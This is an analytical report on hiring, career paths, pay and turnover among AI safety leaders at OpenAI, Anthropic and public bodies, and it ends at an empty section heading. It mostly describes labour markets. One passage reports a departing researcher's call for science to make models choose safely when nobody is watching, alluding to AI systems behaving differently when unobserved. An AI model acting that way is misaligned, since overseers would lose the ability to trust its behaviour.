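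She had expected many more leadership jobs to need a technical background. The job board labels only the most important skills for each job, so some of the other posts probably needed research knowledge too, and she suspects that many senior jobs are never listed there. Even so, if employers often wanted leaders with a research record, more of their advertisements would probably show it. Most organisations in the sample seem to want a manager who understands the field. The demand for one person with both skills may be confined to a few posts at frontier companies and public bodies. If so, the shortage is narrower than general talk of missing leaders suggests.

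None of these studies reports asking employers whether candidates had briefed a board, or whether that mattered. Many of the organisations are small nonprofits whose chief executive deals with the board, so the subject may not have come up. Field-builders, who work to bring people, money and organisations into AI safety, also did most of the interviewing. They mainly wanted to know whom to train, so they sensibly asked about coding and research taste, but the studies contain almost nothing about the job of a safety executive at a company like OpenAI.

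### The applicants' side

In 2026, a small team ran two interview projects on how AI safety organisations hire generalists, meaning people who work in operations, programme management or organisation-building rather than research. The team's first two members were trying to move into the field themselves and said this made them more likely to see a problem.

For the first project, they approached about 20 organisations and published findings from seven interviews (one a follow-up with an earlier interviewee) and one written reply. Most of the organisations worked on governance or field-building. Personal connections were the most reliable way into these organisations. The difficulty of hiring varied. The head of one small research organisation had filled its last difficult operations post through a referral and no longer considered hiring a major problem.

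The second project added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with employers and recruiters. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy, technology and consulting, described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, with two work tests totalling eight hours. Another found in the final round that the interviewer didn't know the work they had already submitted. Seven came to feel that continuing was unsustainable, and five began building something of their own instead.

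One employer received 670 applications for a single job. Recruiters described CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and applicants who couldn't talk about the experience they had listed. With that many applications, some made with AI, a recommendation from someone the employer trusts becomes more attractive.

The applicants' accounts probably overstate how hard it is for the average experienced person to enter the field. Most of these interviewees volunteered after reading the first article, which was about that difficulty, and people who had entered easily had less reason to reply. The team also didn't separate people who had succeeded from those still trying. But the accounts are specific, and some of the complaints, such as an interviewer not having read the candidate's work, would be faults in any hiring process.

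*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes one freelance web designer's attempt to move into the field. Marais spent six months treating her paid work as a side project while she redesigned one AI safety website and part of another as a volunteer. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract. One reader replied that if demand for generalists were so great, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job, and that people should at least say the shortage is of *highly skilled* generalists.

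That distinction applies even more strongly to safety executives. Most of the people in these studies were looking for work in operations, communications or policy, and none is described as a machine-learning researcher with board experience. Their difficulties show that employers are very selective, but do not show that employers have rejected anyone who could have run safety at a frontier company.

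### Whether personal references shut out able people

According to MATS, employers now give the most weight to having worked directly with a candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. They find this more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. They learn little from ordinary academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. It makes sense to rely on the most dependable evidence when supervisors have no time to help a bad hire improve.

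Hiring through personal contacts disadvantages people whom nobody in the field knows. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* guesses that as many as 30 to 50% of paid jobs may go to people who never went through an open application round. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, wrote in a reply to Marais that putting "senior" in the title could deter talented young people, and that asking for people who had already done the job would exclude those who could learn it. Asking for referrals worked well, he wrote, but "means I don't hire from outside my circle".

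Employers say that outsiders often lack context, meaning knowledge of the field's ideas, people and priorities. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons this matters in a senior hire. Someone who stands in for the leadership needs to know why the organisation makes its choices. For example, a group that expects dramatic advances in AI within a few years will spend its money differently from an ordinary charity. People also do better work when they believe in the mission. Finally, busy staff have little time to teach a newcomer. But outsiders have few ways to practise or demonstrate this kind of judgement before someone hires them, which 80,000 Hours calls a "chicken and egg" problem.

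How serious this barrier is depends on how fast people can learn. Several participants in the first project on generalists thought a competent senior professional could learn enough context for most such jobs in weeks. They described one hire with no AI safety experience who did so and made the organisation much more efficient. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests a week of reading and a weekend workshop. A commenter on the proposal doubted that this was enough, partly because it is harder to learn to see the world as someone else in the field does than to memorise their position. The commenter also thought that a difficult route into the field usefully selects for commitment, but admitted that family obligations could stop even committed people from taking it.

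One successful hire shows that an outsider can acquire the missing context, though not that outsiders usually learn quickly. The context listed in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* includes well-known figures in the movement, popular books and the views of prominent opponents. Some of this would help a person get on with colleagues, but little of it would help them decide whether a safeguard works or explain to a director what happens if it fails. Employers who screen for it could accept a well-connected junior and reject a security chief who has spent years explaining such failures to directors.

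Employers told MATS that direct government experience was the key gap in governance hiring. But a public-health professional with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in US federal, state and local government, described a different attitude in reply to one of the posts on generalists. Several people in AI safety had told them that former officials were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. If that attitude is common, employers are turning away some people with the experience they say they need.

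Whether the field has enough qualified applicants also depends on what employers count as qualified. One hiring manager in the second project routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Two organisations launching a training programme for generalists reported that advertisements for generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, but that no more than five meet the core requirements. Those requirements included general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety. At least part of the shortage they describe comes from requiring applicants to have all three when they are hired.

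Employers see how their recruits perform but almost never find out how rejected candidates would have done, so they notice bad hires but not the good candidates they missed. One organisation compared candidates' impressive CVs with their results in work trials. Several candidates with strong operational records did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. This supports employers who distrust credentials, but it is at least as strong a reason to give candidates a fair trial as to rely on references. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that short contracts are an underused way for employers and candidates to find out whether they suit each other.

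So employers have a reasonable case for wanting context, but a weaker one for relying so heavily on personal references to get it. References are even less informative for senior safety posts, because a research colleague has probably never seen the candidate tell a board something it didn't want to hear. MATS proposed that mentors write structured evaluations, but these would cover research taste, speed, communication and independence, which mentors can observe during a project.

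## How research, policy and safety-leadership careers differ

Few research jobs involve briefing a board, so employers rarely see researchers do it. Alignment researchers, AI policy specialists and safety leaders start in different jobs, and different people decide their promotions, so a good record in one career may count for little in another. Job advertisements and career guides from 2025 and 2026 describe the requirements for each career, though employers sometimes hire people who don't meet them.

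### Getting in

Alignment research is the easiest of the three to enter without credentials. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* calls for significant engineering experience, some AI research experience and some familiarity with safety research. Published papers are a plus, and experience can replace a degree. Anthropic conducts all interviews in Python, so applicants must be able to code now. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says strong software engineers could apply for such jobs straight away, and that a PhD at a top-ten machine-learning department would put them on track to lead research.

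Policy specialists usually enter the field with a degree, a job that shows they understand AI, or time in government or on a campaign, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. They need to know how AI systems work but don't need to do research. Senior posts often require a master's degree in policy, a law degree or a PhD. Contacts matter from the start, and 80,000 Hours considers 20 to 30 informal conversations normal for someone trying to break into a new part of Washington. Most federal jobs also require US citizenship, and a past donation to one party can rule someone out of many jobs with the other.

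Safety leadership has no entry-level jobs. Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* runs the process behind the company's safety framework, which includes tracking what the framework requires for each model, getting risk reports finished on time and taking new versions of the policy through board approval. Anthropic wants at least eight years of experience running compliance or governance programmes in which a missed step had real consequences. Candidates must be able to read a technical evaluation, ask the right questions and write a short decision memo, but Anthropic doesn't ask for a research record. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted deep technical expertise in its head of preparedness and didn't mention a board in the job listing. The two jobs therefore draw on different careers, although both are close to the same kind of decision.

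### Promotion and publication

Researchers advance by producing work that other researchers respect. At the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a specialist in biological AI can qualify for one grade with a year of relevant research. The next grade up requires evidence of leadership in the field, such as highly cited publications or an influential benchmark. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks for a record of good work in papers, blog posts or another public form.

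Researchers are judged mostly by other specialists, who in AI safety are not always academics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. A professor moving into the field may therefore have to earn a reputation again.

Policy specialists advance when decision makers come to trust them. 80,000 Hours recommends commenting on draft reports, joining working groups and becoming someone colleagues want to consult, and warns that having the right ideas is only part of succeeding in Washington. Think-tank staff publish under their own names, but much government work goes into memos, briefings and bills that don't name an author. Companies also employ policy specialists, including one at Anthropic who handles the policy side of every major model release.

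CAISI's cyber experts are an exception, because the agency promotes them partly for explaining technical work. The higher of two grades requires a year of expert technical work that included turning low-level data into assessments that convey the "so what" to senior leaders, which is close to what a safety leader does for a board. CAISI recruits for the job under a special authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, but the post requires an existing top-secret clearance, which would make candidates scarce anyway.

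Executives and, less often, directors judge a safety leader's work. Anthropic wants its programme manager to write approval papers that need little reworking, and to stay calm when a launch date conflicts with a safety obligation. The company's published frameworks and risk reports don't show which employee found a problem or persuaded the board to act on it.

### How long it takes to become senior

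Employers state some minimum requirements, but these say little about how long people usually take. The ranges in the last column are judgements.

| Career | What employers ask for | Likely time to become senior |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | Four or more years in AI safety and experience of leading large research efforts, for a technical lead at OpenAI | 5 to 10 years, including any PhD |
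| AI policy specialist | Often an advanced degree; for CAISI's higher cyber grade, at least a year at the level below | 8 to 15 years in the civil service, sometimes less for political appointees |
| Safety leader | Eight or more years in compliance or governance to run Anthropic's framework; no stated minimum for OpenAI's head of preparedness | 10 to 15 years |

The research requirement comes from OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* role. Someone who met it in five to ten years and then spent eight years in compliance would need 13 to 18 years. The two can overlap, since a researcher who runs evaluations before releases also learns how a company makes decisions. But the field has perhaps more than doubled since the start of 2023, so few people in it can have had time for both yet.

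Civil servants may take the longest to become senior. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior one. Political appointees can reach senior jobs faster, but they almost always need ties to the president's party and lose their posts when the administration changes.

### What time away costs

People who change careers may lose standing in the one they leave. Researchers worry that their skills will go out of date and that employers will want recent results. Their tools change quickly. For example, UK AISI now requires researchers to build and supervise AI agents while checking the quality of the work, which someone who left research in 2022 would have had little chance to learn.

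The underlying knowledge lasts longer. OpenAI's technical leads work on adversarial training and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model partly on people's ratings of its answers), and both methods are older than ChatGPT. Research taste probably lasts longer still. Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI says how recent a candidate's track record must be, and CAISI's preference for highly cited papers favours older work, since citations take time to build up. Although nobody seems to have measured this, a good researcher who spent three years briefing directors might need months to catch up but probably wouldn't have to start again.

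Knowledge of institutions is hard to get from outside, as employers told MATS, and it also goes out of date. 80,000 Hours warns that its own advice about particular agencies ages quickly. At CAISI, for example, the director left after three months and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily, as Bennet (2026) reported in July in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. A policy specialist who spent those months in a laboratory would have returned to find someone else in charge.

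Research experience has some value in policy, and 80,000 Hours thinks a technical job is often worth more than a generic policy background. But that experience can also count against someone for reasons unrelated to skill. Collin Burns, Chris Fall's predecessor as CAISI director, had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. This is one case from an unusually tense period between Anthropic and the administration, but it makes moving from a frontier company into government look riskier.

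Board work mostly leaves no public record. Outsiders can read a company's framework and some of its risk reports, but they can't read the memo that changed a director's mind. Requests for delay by OpenAI's safety committee became public only in court. A researcher returning from board work to UK AISI would have trouble showing it as a public contribution. They could ask a director for a reference, but it isn't known how much research employers would value one.

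### What a senior researcher gives up

Safety researchers at frontier companies earn a lot before they lead anyone. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) offers $310,000 to $460,000, and its *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, which concerns AI systems that speed up their own development, offers $380,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's alignment researchers get $350,000 to $500,000, and OpenAI's technical leads in safety research get $460,000 to $555,000. OpenAI offered its head of preparedness $555,000 too, for a role leading only a small team. A "lead" title doesn't guarantee higher pay, since OpenAI's *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026) offers $293,000 to $405,000.

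Pay outside research varies more. *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms*, which appears from its standard terms to be an Anthropic post, offers $330,000 to $395,000. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, caps pay at $197,200 for both technical staff (*Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, 2026) and policy staff (*Industry Partnerships Manager*, 2026). Among nonprofits, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers $134,500 to $170,000 for a research fellowship in Washington, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

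The table shows how the salary of a senior researcher who now earns $500,000 would change. That salary is the top of Anthropic's range and near the middle of OpenAI's range for technical leads. The table excludes equity and bonuses and assumes a pound is worth $1.35.

| New post | Advertised pay | Change in salary |
|---|---|---|
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | $555,000 | +$55,000 |
| Policy head, *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* | $330,000–$395,000 | −$105,000 to −$170,000 |
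| Programme manager for the safety framework, Anthropic | $190,000–$235,000 | −$265,000 to −$310,000 |
| Technical staff, NIST | $121,785–$197,200 | −$303,000 to −$378,000 |
| Industry partnerships manager, NIST | $169,279–$197,200 | −$303,000 to −$331,000 |
| Researcher at the top level, UK AISI | £145,000 | About −$304,000 |
| GovAI research fellow, Effective Altruism | $134,500–$170,000 | −$330,000 to −$365,500 |

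Job advertisements give little idea of what nonprofit directors earn. Directors presumably earn more than research fellows, but a director would need $290,000 more than GovAI's best-paid fellow to reach the bottom of OpenAI's pay range for technical leads.

Equity probably makes the real loss larger, since shares in a frontier company may be worth more than the salary. A researcher who changes jobs within the company can keep their shares. US officials generally can't work on matters that affect their own investments, and CAISI's cyber experts must file a financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. Someone who joined CAISI to test a former employer's models would probably have to sell their shares in that company first.

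In the UK, a researcher could take a pay cut by moving into policy, even within government. UK AISI pays its top-level researchers £145,000, made up of a £71,525 base salary and a £73,475 allowance for technical staff. If a policy post at the same grade paid only the base salary, a researcher who moved to it would lose just over half their pay.

The large drop in salary comes in the earlier jobs where a researcher could learn how boards and governments work, and these figures don't suggest that low pay keeps researchers out of the top safety jobs at OpenAI. A researcher who ran Anthropic's framework for three years would give up roughly $800,000 to $930,000 in salary. Researchers who change careers may also start low in the salary range, because Anthropic sets pay partly by a recruit's level on an internal ladder, which depends on work experience and education.

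### Whether AI safety rewards researchers more than leaders

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that leading an AI safety organisation brings few extra rewards. He says researchers tend to have higher status, better pay and easier access to important offices and advisers, so a talented person does best by staying in research. Kidd traces this to the field's academic roots and to podcasts and career guides that feature researchers more than organisers. He warns that the post contains "a lot of hot takes" and that he has a conflict of interest, because he founded and runs the kind of organisation he wants people to value.

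Kidd's numbers come from MATS. Applications from would-be mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and those from would-be fellows 1.8-fold, but the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. If those rates held for two years, fellow applications would more than triple while the research workforce grew by just over half. Something other than a lack of applicants is therefore limiting the field's growth. It could be a lack of people to build organisations, as he believes, but a lack of money or of senior researchers to supervise would produce the same pattern.

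Kidd also observes that many successful founders, such as Beth Barnes and Marius Hobbhahn, hold research-heavy roles. He takes this as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige. It could equally mean that an organisation whose main product is research needs a leader who can judge it. Several replies to *AI safety undervalues founders* take this view. One commenter thought that founders have to make hard judgements without a mentor, and that people usually shouldn't found an organisation before gaining experience in the field. The same commenter considered founding "already pretty high status", at least once the organisation has some momentum. Another thought MATS's biggest problem was that almost none of its own staff were great researchers.

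The pay figures support Kidd's view for mid-level jobs but contradict it for the most senior ones. Anthropic pays the person who runs its framework about half what it pays an alignment researcher, although it calls the job one of its most consequential programme management roles. OpenAI's head of preparedness earns as much as its best-paid technical leads.

A good objection to the whole argument is that many leaders never had a research offer to give up. People who come from operations, law or policy compare a leadership job with other jobs in those fields, and for them the field rewards leadership well. A programme manager earning $235,000, for example, would more than double their salary by becoming head of preparedness at $555,000.

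But the objection doesn't apply to dual-skilled candidates, who can usually get a research job. At OpenAI, a technical lead at the top of the salary range would get no pay rise for becoming head of preparedness, a job the chief executive called stressful. They might still move for the influence, but if they don't want influence, or the job doesn't bring much of it, they have little reason to.

### Routes from research to the boardroom

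None of these employers advertises a career path from research to regular work with boards, though people can still get there by several irregular routes.

Running a safety framework gives the most direct practice in working with a board. The duties in an older Anthropic job advertisement, *Risk Manager, Responsible Scaling Team*, included helping the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, to brief the board on risks. When Anthropic sought a head of responsible scaling, it asked for experience in AI with a strong focus on safety or ethics, a record of leading work across teams, and skill at explaining technical ideas to non-specialists. A researcher with some management experience could have fitted that description well.

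More recent jobs suit researchers less. An earlier 2026 version of Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* was for a "pragmatic generalist" and paid up to $285,000. The later version requires eight years in compliance or governance and pays up to $235,000. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* is also mainly a coordination job, bringing together views from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. People in these jobs learn how release decisions work, but few senior researchers would take one at half their salary.

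A researcher can get some of the same practice without changing careers. OpenAI expects its researchers on self-improvement risks to win other staff's support and turn technical work into "established institutional practices", and it pays them as researchers. Someone who did this well would know how the company makes decisions and keep a current research record. They would still need a chance to meet directors, which a company could easily provide by having researchers present their own findings to the board.

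A chief of staff usually helps the chief executive prepare for important meetings, so the job can involve a lot of board work. But employers treat it as an operational job, and there is little sign that researchers regularly take it. A researcher who took the job would probably have to stop doing research.

Government placements last long enough to teach a researcher how officials make decisions. The California Council on Science and Technology, for example, advertised through Effective Altruism for a mid-career AI expert to work full time in the state's technology department from May 2026 to June 2027. A year away does limited damage to a research career. UK AISI offers a longer stay in government with time for research and, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, opportunities to publish. The institute can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs, but non-technical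 staff must meet civil service nationality rules. A foreign researcher there could therefore advise officials but might be unable to move into a policy post.

Founding an organisation is the route that best preserves a research record. Founders of research nonprofits can keep leading papers while they report to a board, raise money and defend their plans to people outside the field. They also don't have to wait for an employer to offer them a suitable post. But many new organisations fail, and a small nonprofit's board may never have to decide anything as contested as a model release. Successful founders are also hard to recruit for a company's safety job, because they would have to leave an organisation that may depend on them.

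## Who has held the senior safety posts at AI companies, and for how long

Most of the people who have run safety at frontier companies were already researchers there when they took the job. A few came from a university or a competitor, and hardly any came from government or a small nonprofit. OpenAI has had at least nine safety leaders since 2023, and Anthropic has had two.

OpenAI set up most of its senior safety posts in 2023, after its head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), the company had stopped looking for a successor by December and divided the work among three teams. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI smarter than humans, and Preparedness on assessing models for serious risks.

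The table lists the people who have led those teams, the vice-president now above them, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety framework. Tenures are rounded to the nearest month, and those of current holders are counted to early December 2026.

| Post | Holder | Background | Time in post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment co-lead, OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | July 2023 to May 2024 (10 months) | Resigned |
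| Superalignment co-lead, OpenAI | Jan Leike | In-house researcher | July 2023 to May 2024 (10 months) | Resigned over the company's priorities |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Aleksander Madry | Professor at MIT | October 2023 to July 2024 (9 months) | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Industry researcher and manager | July 2024 to March 2025 (8 months) | Moved to other work at OpenAI |
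| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | *Vacant* | | April 2025 to February 2026 (10 months) | |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Dylan Scandinaro | Product manager, then technical staff at Anthropic | February to July 2026 (6 months) | Moved to self-improvement risks |
| Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Lilian Weng | In-house researcher | December 2023 or earlier to November 2024 (at least 11 months) | Left and co-founded a company |
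| Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Johannes Heidecke | In-house safety analyst | November 2024 to July 2026 (20 months) | Left after a reorganisation |
| Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Saachi Jain | In-house leader of safety teams | Since July 2026 (5 months) | In post |
| Vice-president of research and safety, OpenAI | Mia Glaese | In-house head of alignment | Since July 2026 (5 months) | In post |
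| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Sam McCandlish | Co-founder and researcher | September 2023 to October 2024 (13 months) | Handed over and stayed as chief technology officer |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Jared Kaplan | Co-founder and chief science officer | Since October 2024 (26 months) | Apparently still in post |

A few entries are simplified. Tech Digest reports that Candela and Weng jointly ran preparedness when OpenAI moved Madry, so Weng had two jobs for about four months. OpenAI told staff that it had reassigned Madry, but Palazzolo's report for The Information was headlined *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The end of Scandinaro's tenure is disputed because OpenAI denies disbanding his team.

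### Who holds the posts now

At OpenAI, Glaese is responsible for research and safety, and Jain reports to her. Jain started as interim head while the company looked for a permanent successor to Heidecke. By August a spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", without "interim". Scandinaro still works at the company, now on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). OpenAI has not said whether anyone still has the title of head of preparedness.

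AI Productivity reported that Kaplan took over from McCandlish at Anthropic when the company revised its framework in October 2024. The current framework describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff", so it doesn't confirm that Kaplan still has the job. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* quotes him on his new research subjects, including scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check). He was still managing alignment researchers there in January 2026, a research job without company-wide responsibility for safety.

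The calculations below leave out three people at other companies because it is uncertain whether all three still have their roles. Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. Meta recruited Summer Yue from the data company Scale AI in 2025 to lead alignment in its superintelligence laboratory. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI in 2023, a role without executive responsibility.

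### How many had both skills

Of the 11 people in the table, one was a professor, one had mainly been a product manager, and the other nine were researchers or had risen through safety teams. None of the 11 was a lawyer, which is a little surprising because lawyers probably have the most practice at telling directors about risks they don't want to hear about.

Sutskever clearly had both skills when he became co-lead of Superalignment. He was among the most cited researchers in machine learning, and he sat on OpenAI's board until the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Candela very probably had both skills too. He had published influential work on Gaussian processes, a statistical method for making predictions, and had served on the board of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Kaplan and McCandlish were respected researchers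 who had helped found Anthropic, so they had presumably dealt with its directors.

So four of the 11 had worked with a board before their appointment, though for two of them this is inferred. There is no public sign that the other seven had, but this is weak evidence that they hadn't, since board work is mostly private. Weng, Heidecke, Glaese and Jain all worked at OpenAI before they were promoted, and any of them could have presented results to the board.

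Three of the four had both skills because they had co-founded the company. Only Candela had got his board experience elsewhere. Employers can't recruit more co-founders, and no training programme produces them. If companies need people with both skills, they have mostly managed without them or used their own founders.

Scandinaro's appointment is the best public evidence of the background OpenAI chose when it could recruit from anywhere. According to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, he spent nearly three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, working on synthetic data for its Gemini models, and then about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff. He had earlier worked at the software companies Palantir and Unity and at Everyday Robots. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role". Either nobody with a stronger research record and board experience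 was available, or Altman thought other qualities mattered more. The advertisement listed neither a research record nor board experience as a requirement, so the second explanation is at least as likely.

The people who could both do alignment research and work with boards didn't stay longer. Sutskever co-led Superalignment for 10 months and Candela ran preparedness for eight, while Heidecke, who had no known board experience when he started, stayed for 20 months.

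### How long people stay

Eight of the periods in the table have ended, after an average of about 11 months. But that average is too low as an estimate of how long people typically stay, because it leaves out everyone still in post, including Kaplan, who has probably served longest. A better estimate counts everybody's time:

**average stay = total months served by all holders ÷ number of periods that have ended**

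The eight finished periods total 87 months and the three current ones about 36. Dividing the combined 123 months by the eight finished periods gives an estimated average stay of roughly 15 months. If Scandinaro is counted as still in post, the estimate is 127 ÷ 7, or about 18 months. Both estimates assume that people are equally likely to leave in any month. With so few cases, one more long stay would change them noticeably.

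Short stays can make candidates look scarce even if their number doesn't change. If people stayed 15 to 18 months, the 15 senior posts counted earlier would need 10 to 12 new people a year, compared with five if they stayed three years. At the shorter stays, even the larger illustrative pool of 13 or 14 available candidates would run out in little more than a year. Doubling how long people stay would help employers as much as doubling the number of candidates.

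The average also depends heavily on OpenAI, especially its preparedness post. From October 2023 to the end of July 2026, that post had three main holders, who stayed less than eight months on average, and it was vacant for 10 of the 33 months.

### Why the preparedness post was empty

The 10-month vacancy in OpenAI's $555,000 safety job is probably weak evidence that nobody could do it. Altman announced the search on 27 December 2025 and named Scandinaro 38 days later, on 3 February 2026, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026). That is quick for a senior executive, although OpenAI may have been talking to candidates before it advertised.

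OpenAI seems to have chosen not to have a head of preparedness for most of the vacancy. When Candela left the post in spring 2025, a spokesperson said that the company had put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal, a longtime employee, chaired. The company apparently decided later that it wanted someone in charge of preparedness.

OpenAI's top communications post is a useful comparison because nobody thinks there is a worldwide shortage of communications executives. It had no permanent holder from January 2026 until early December, the agreed start date for Jill Hazelbaker, a president of Uber. UA.News' *Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to join OpenAI*, relaying a report by Fortune, reports that she declined the job when OpenAI first offered it in the spring. The company hired a recruiting firm in the summer and said in September that it was in no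 hurry. The post was empty for about 11 months, slightly longer than the preparedness post, so OpenAI can be slow to fill a job for reasons unrelated to how many people could do it.

OpenAI's safety leaders don't obviously leave sooner than comparable executives at the company, though there are too few public cases to be sure. Denise Dresser became chief revenue officer in December 2025 and announced her exit about eight months later, in August 2026. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, also left that month, but after many years. One source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described the departures across the company as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

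### What the leavers said

Leike gave the clearest account of leaving because of a conflict with the company. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership. Later press reports said his team never got the 20% of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised it. If so, Leike lacked the authority to obtain the resources his team needed.

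The other departures fit this explanation less well. Weng left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, which suggests that she had attractive alternatives. Candela wrote that managing had disconnected him from hands-on work since 2009, and he became an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. He later took over recruiting at OpenAI, so he cannot have objected to managing for long. Madry didn't choose to leave. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes Heidecke's employer on his exit but not Heidecke himself.

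A departing executive's silence is hard to interpret, particularly in the earlier cases. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees who wanted to keep shares they had already earned to sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it. The practice became public the day after Leike left. Even without such an agreement, an executive who hopes to work in the industry again has good reasons not to criticise a former employer.

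Much of the sharpest criticism has come from people below the senior posts. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, left in October 2024 because he thought he could "be more effective externally". His colleague Rosie Campbell then left, and PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that she gave his departure and the closure of their team as reasons. One exit can cause another, which would leave fewer candidates for future senior posts.

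Anthropic had a similar departure in February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his letter as saying that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). He gave no specific reason for leaving and said he planned to study poetry. His words could reflect a complaint about authority, exhaustion or a change of vocation.

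### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, a safety transparency lead in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, left the company at the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Jain headed the team. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* overstates Robinson's role by calling him the company's "former safety lead". Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

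His case is still relevant because writing those reports is close to the explaining half of a safety leader's job. If his launches were evenly spaced, there was one every three and a half months.

Robinson complained mainly about OpenAI's pace and culture. Mint reported that he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take the care he thinks necessary. He also thought its approach to safety began with too much optimism about solving problems as they come up. He asked AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and called for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that he should have stayed to fight for fundamental change, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible.

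A more senior title might not have helped Robinson. He did not describe being overruled on a particular launch, and a head of safety with the same launch dates would have had just as little time. More authority would have met his objection only if it included the power to slow the company down. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely during training. It also said it will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

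### Trust after the dismissals

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and that there had been a further breach of trust. It also said it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for advocating for safety, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI has not made the evidence public, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

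Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight council. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that staff used to be able to disagree openly and draw on outside experts, and that colleagues no longer know where the limits are. It asks for clear procedures. The complaint is more about trust than rank. A safety leader depends on researchers to pass on bad news early, and they are less likely to do so if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

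Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss Wang, Balesni and Korbak, it lost three people who might later have held senior safety posts. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and then helped run OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. None of the three held a senior post, but all had experience explaining technical evidence to people outside their team.

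### The 2026 reorganisation

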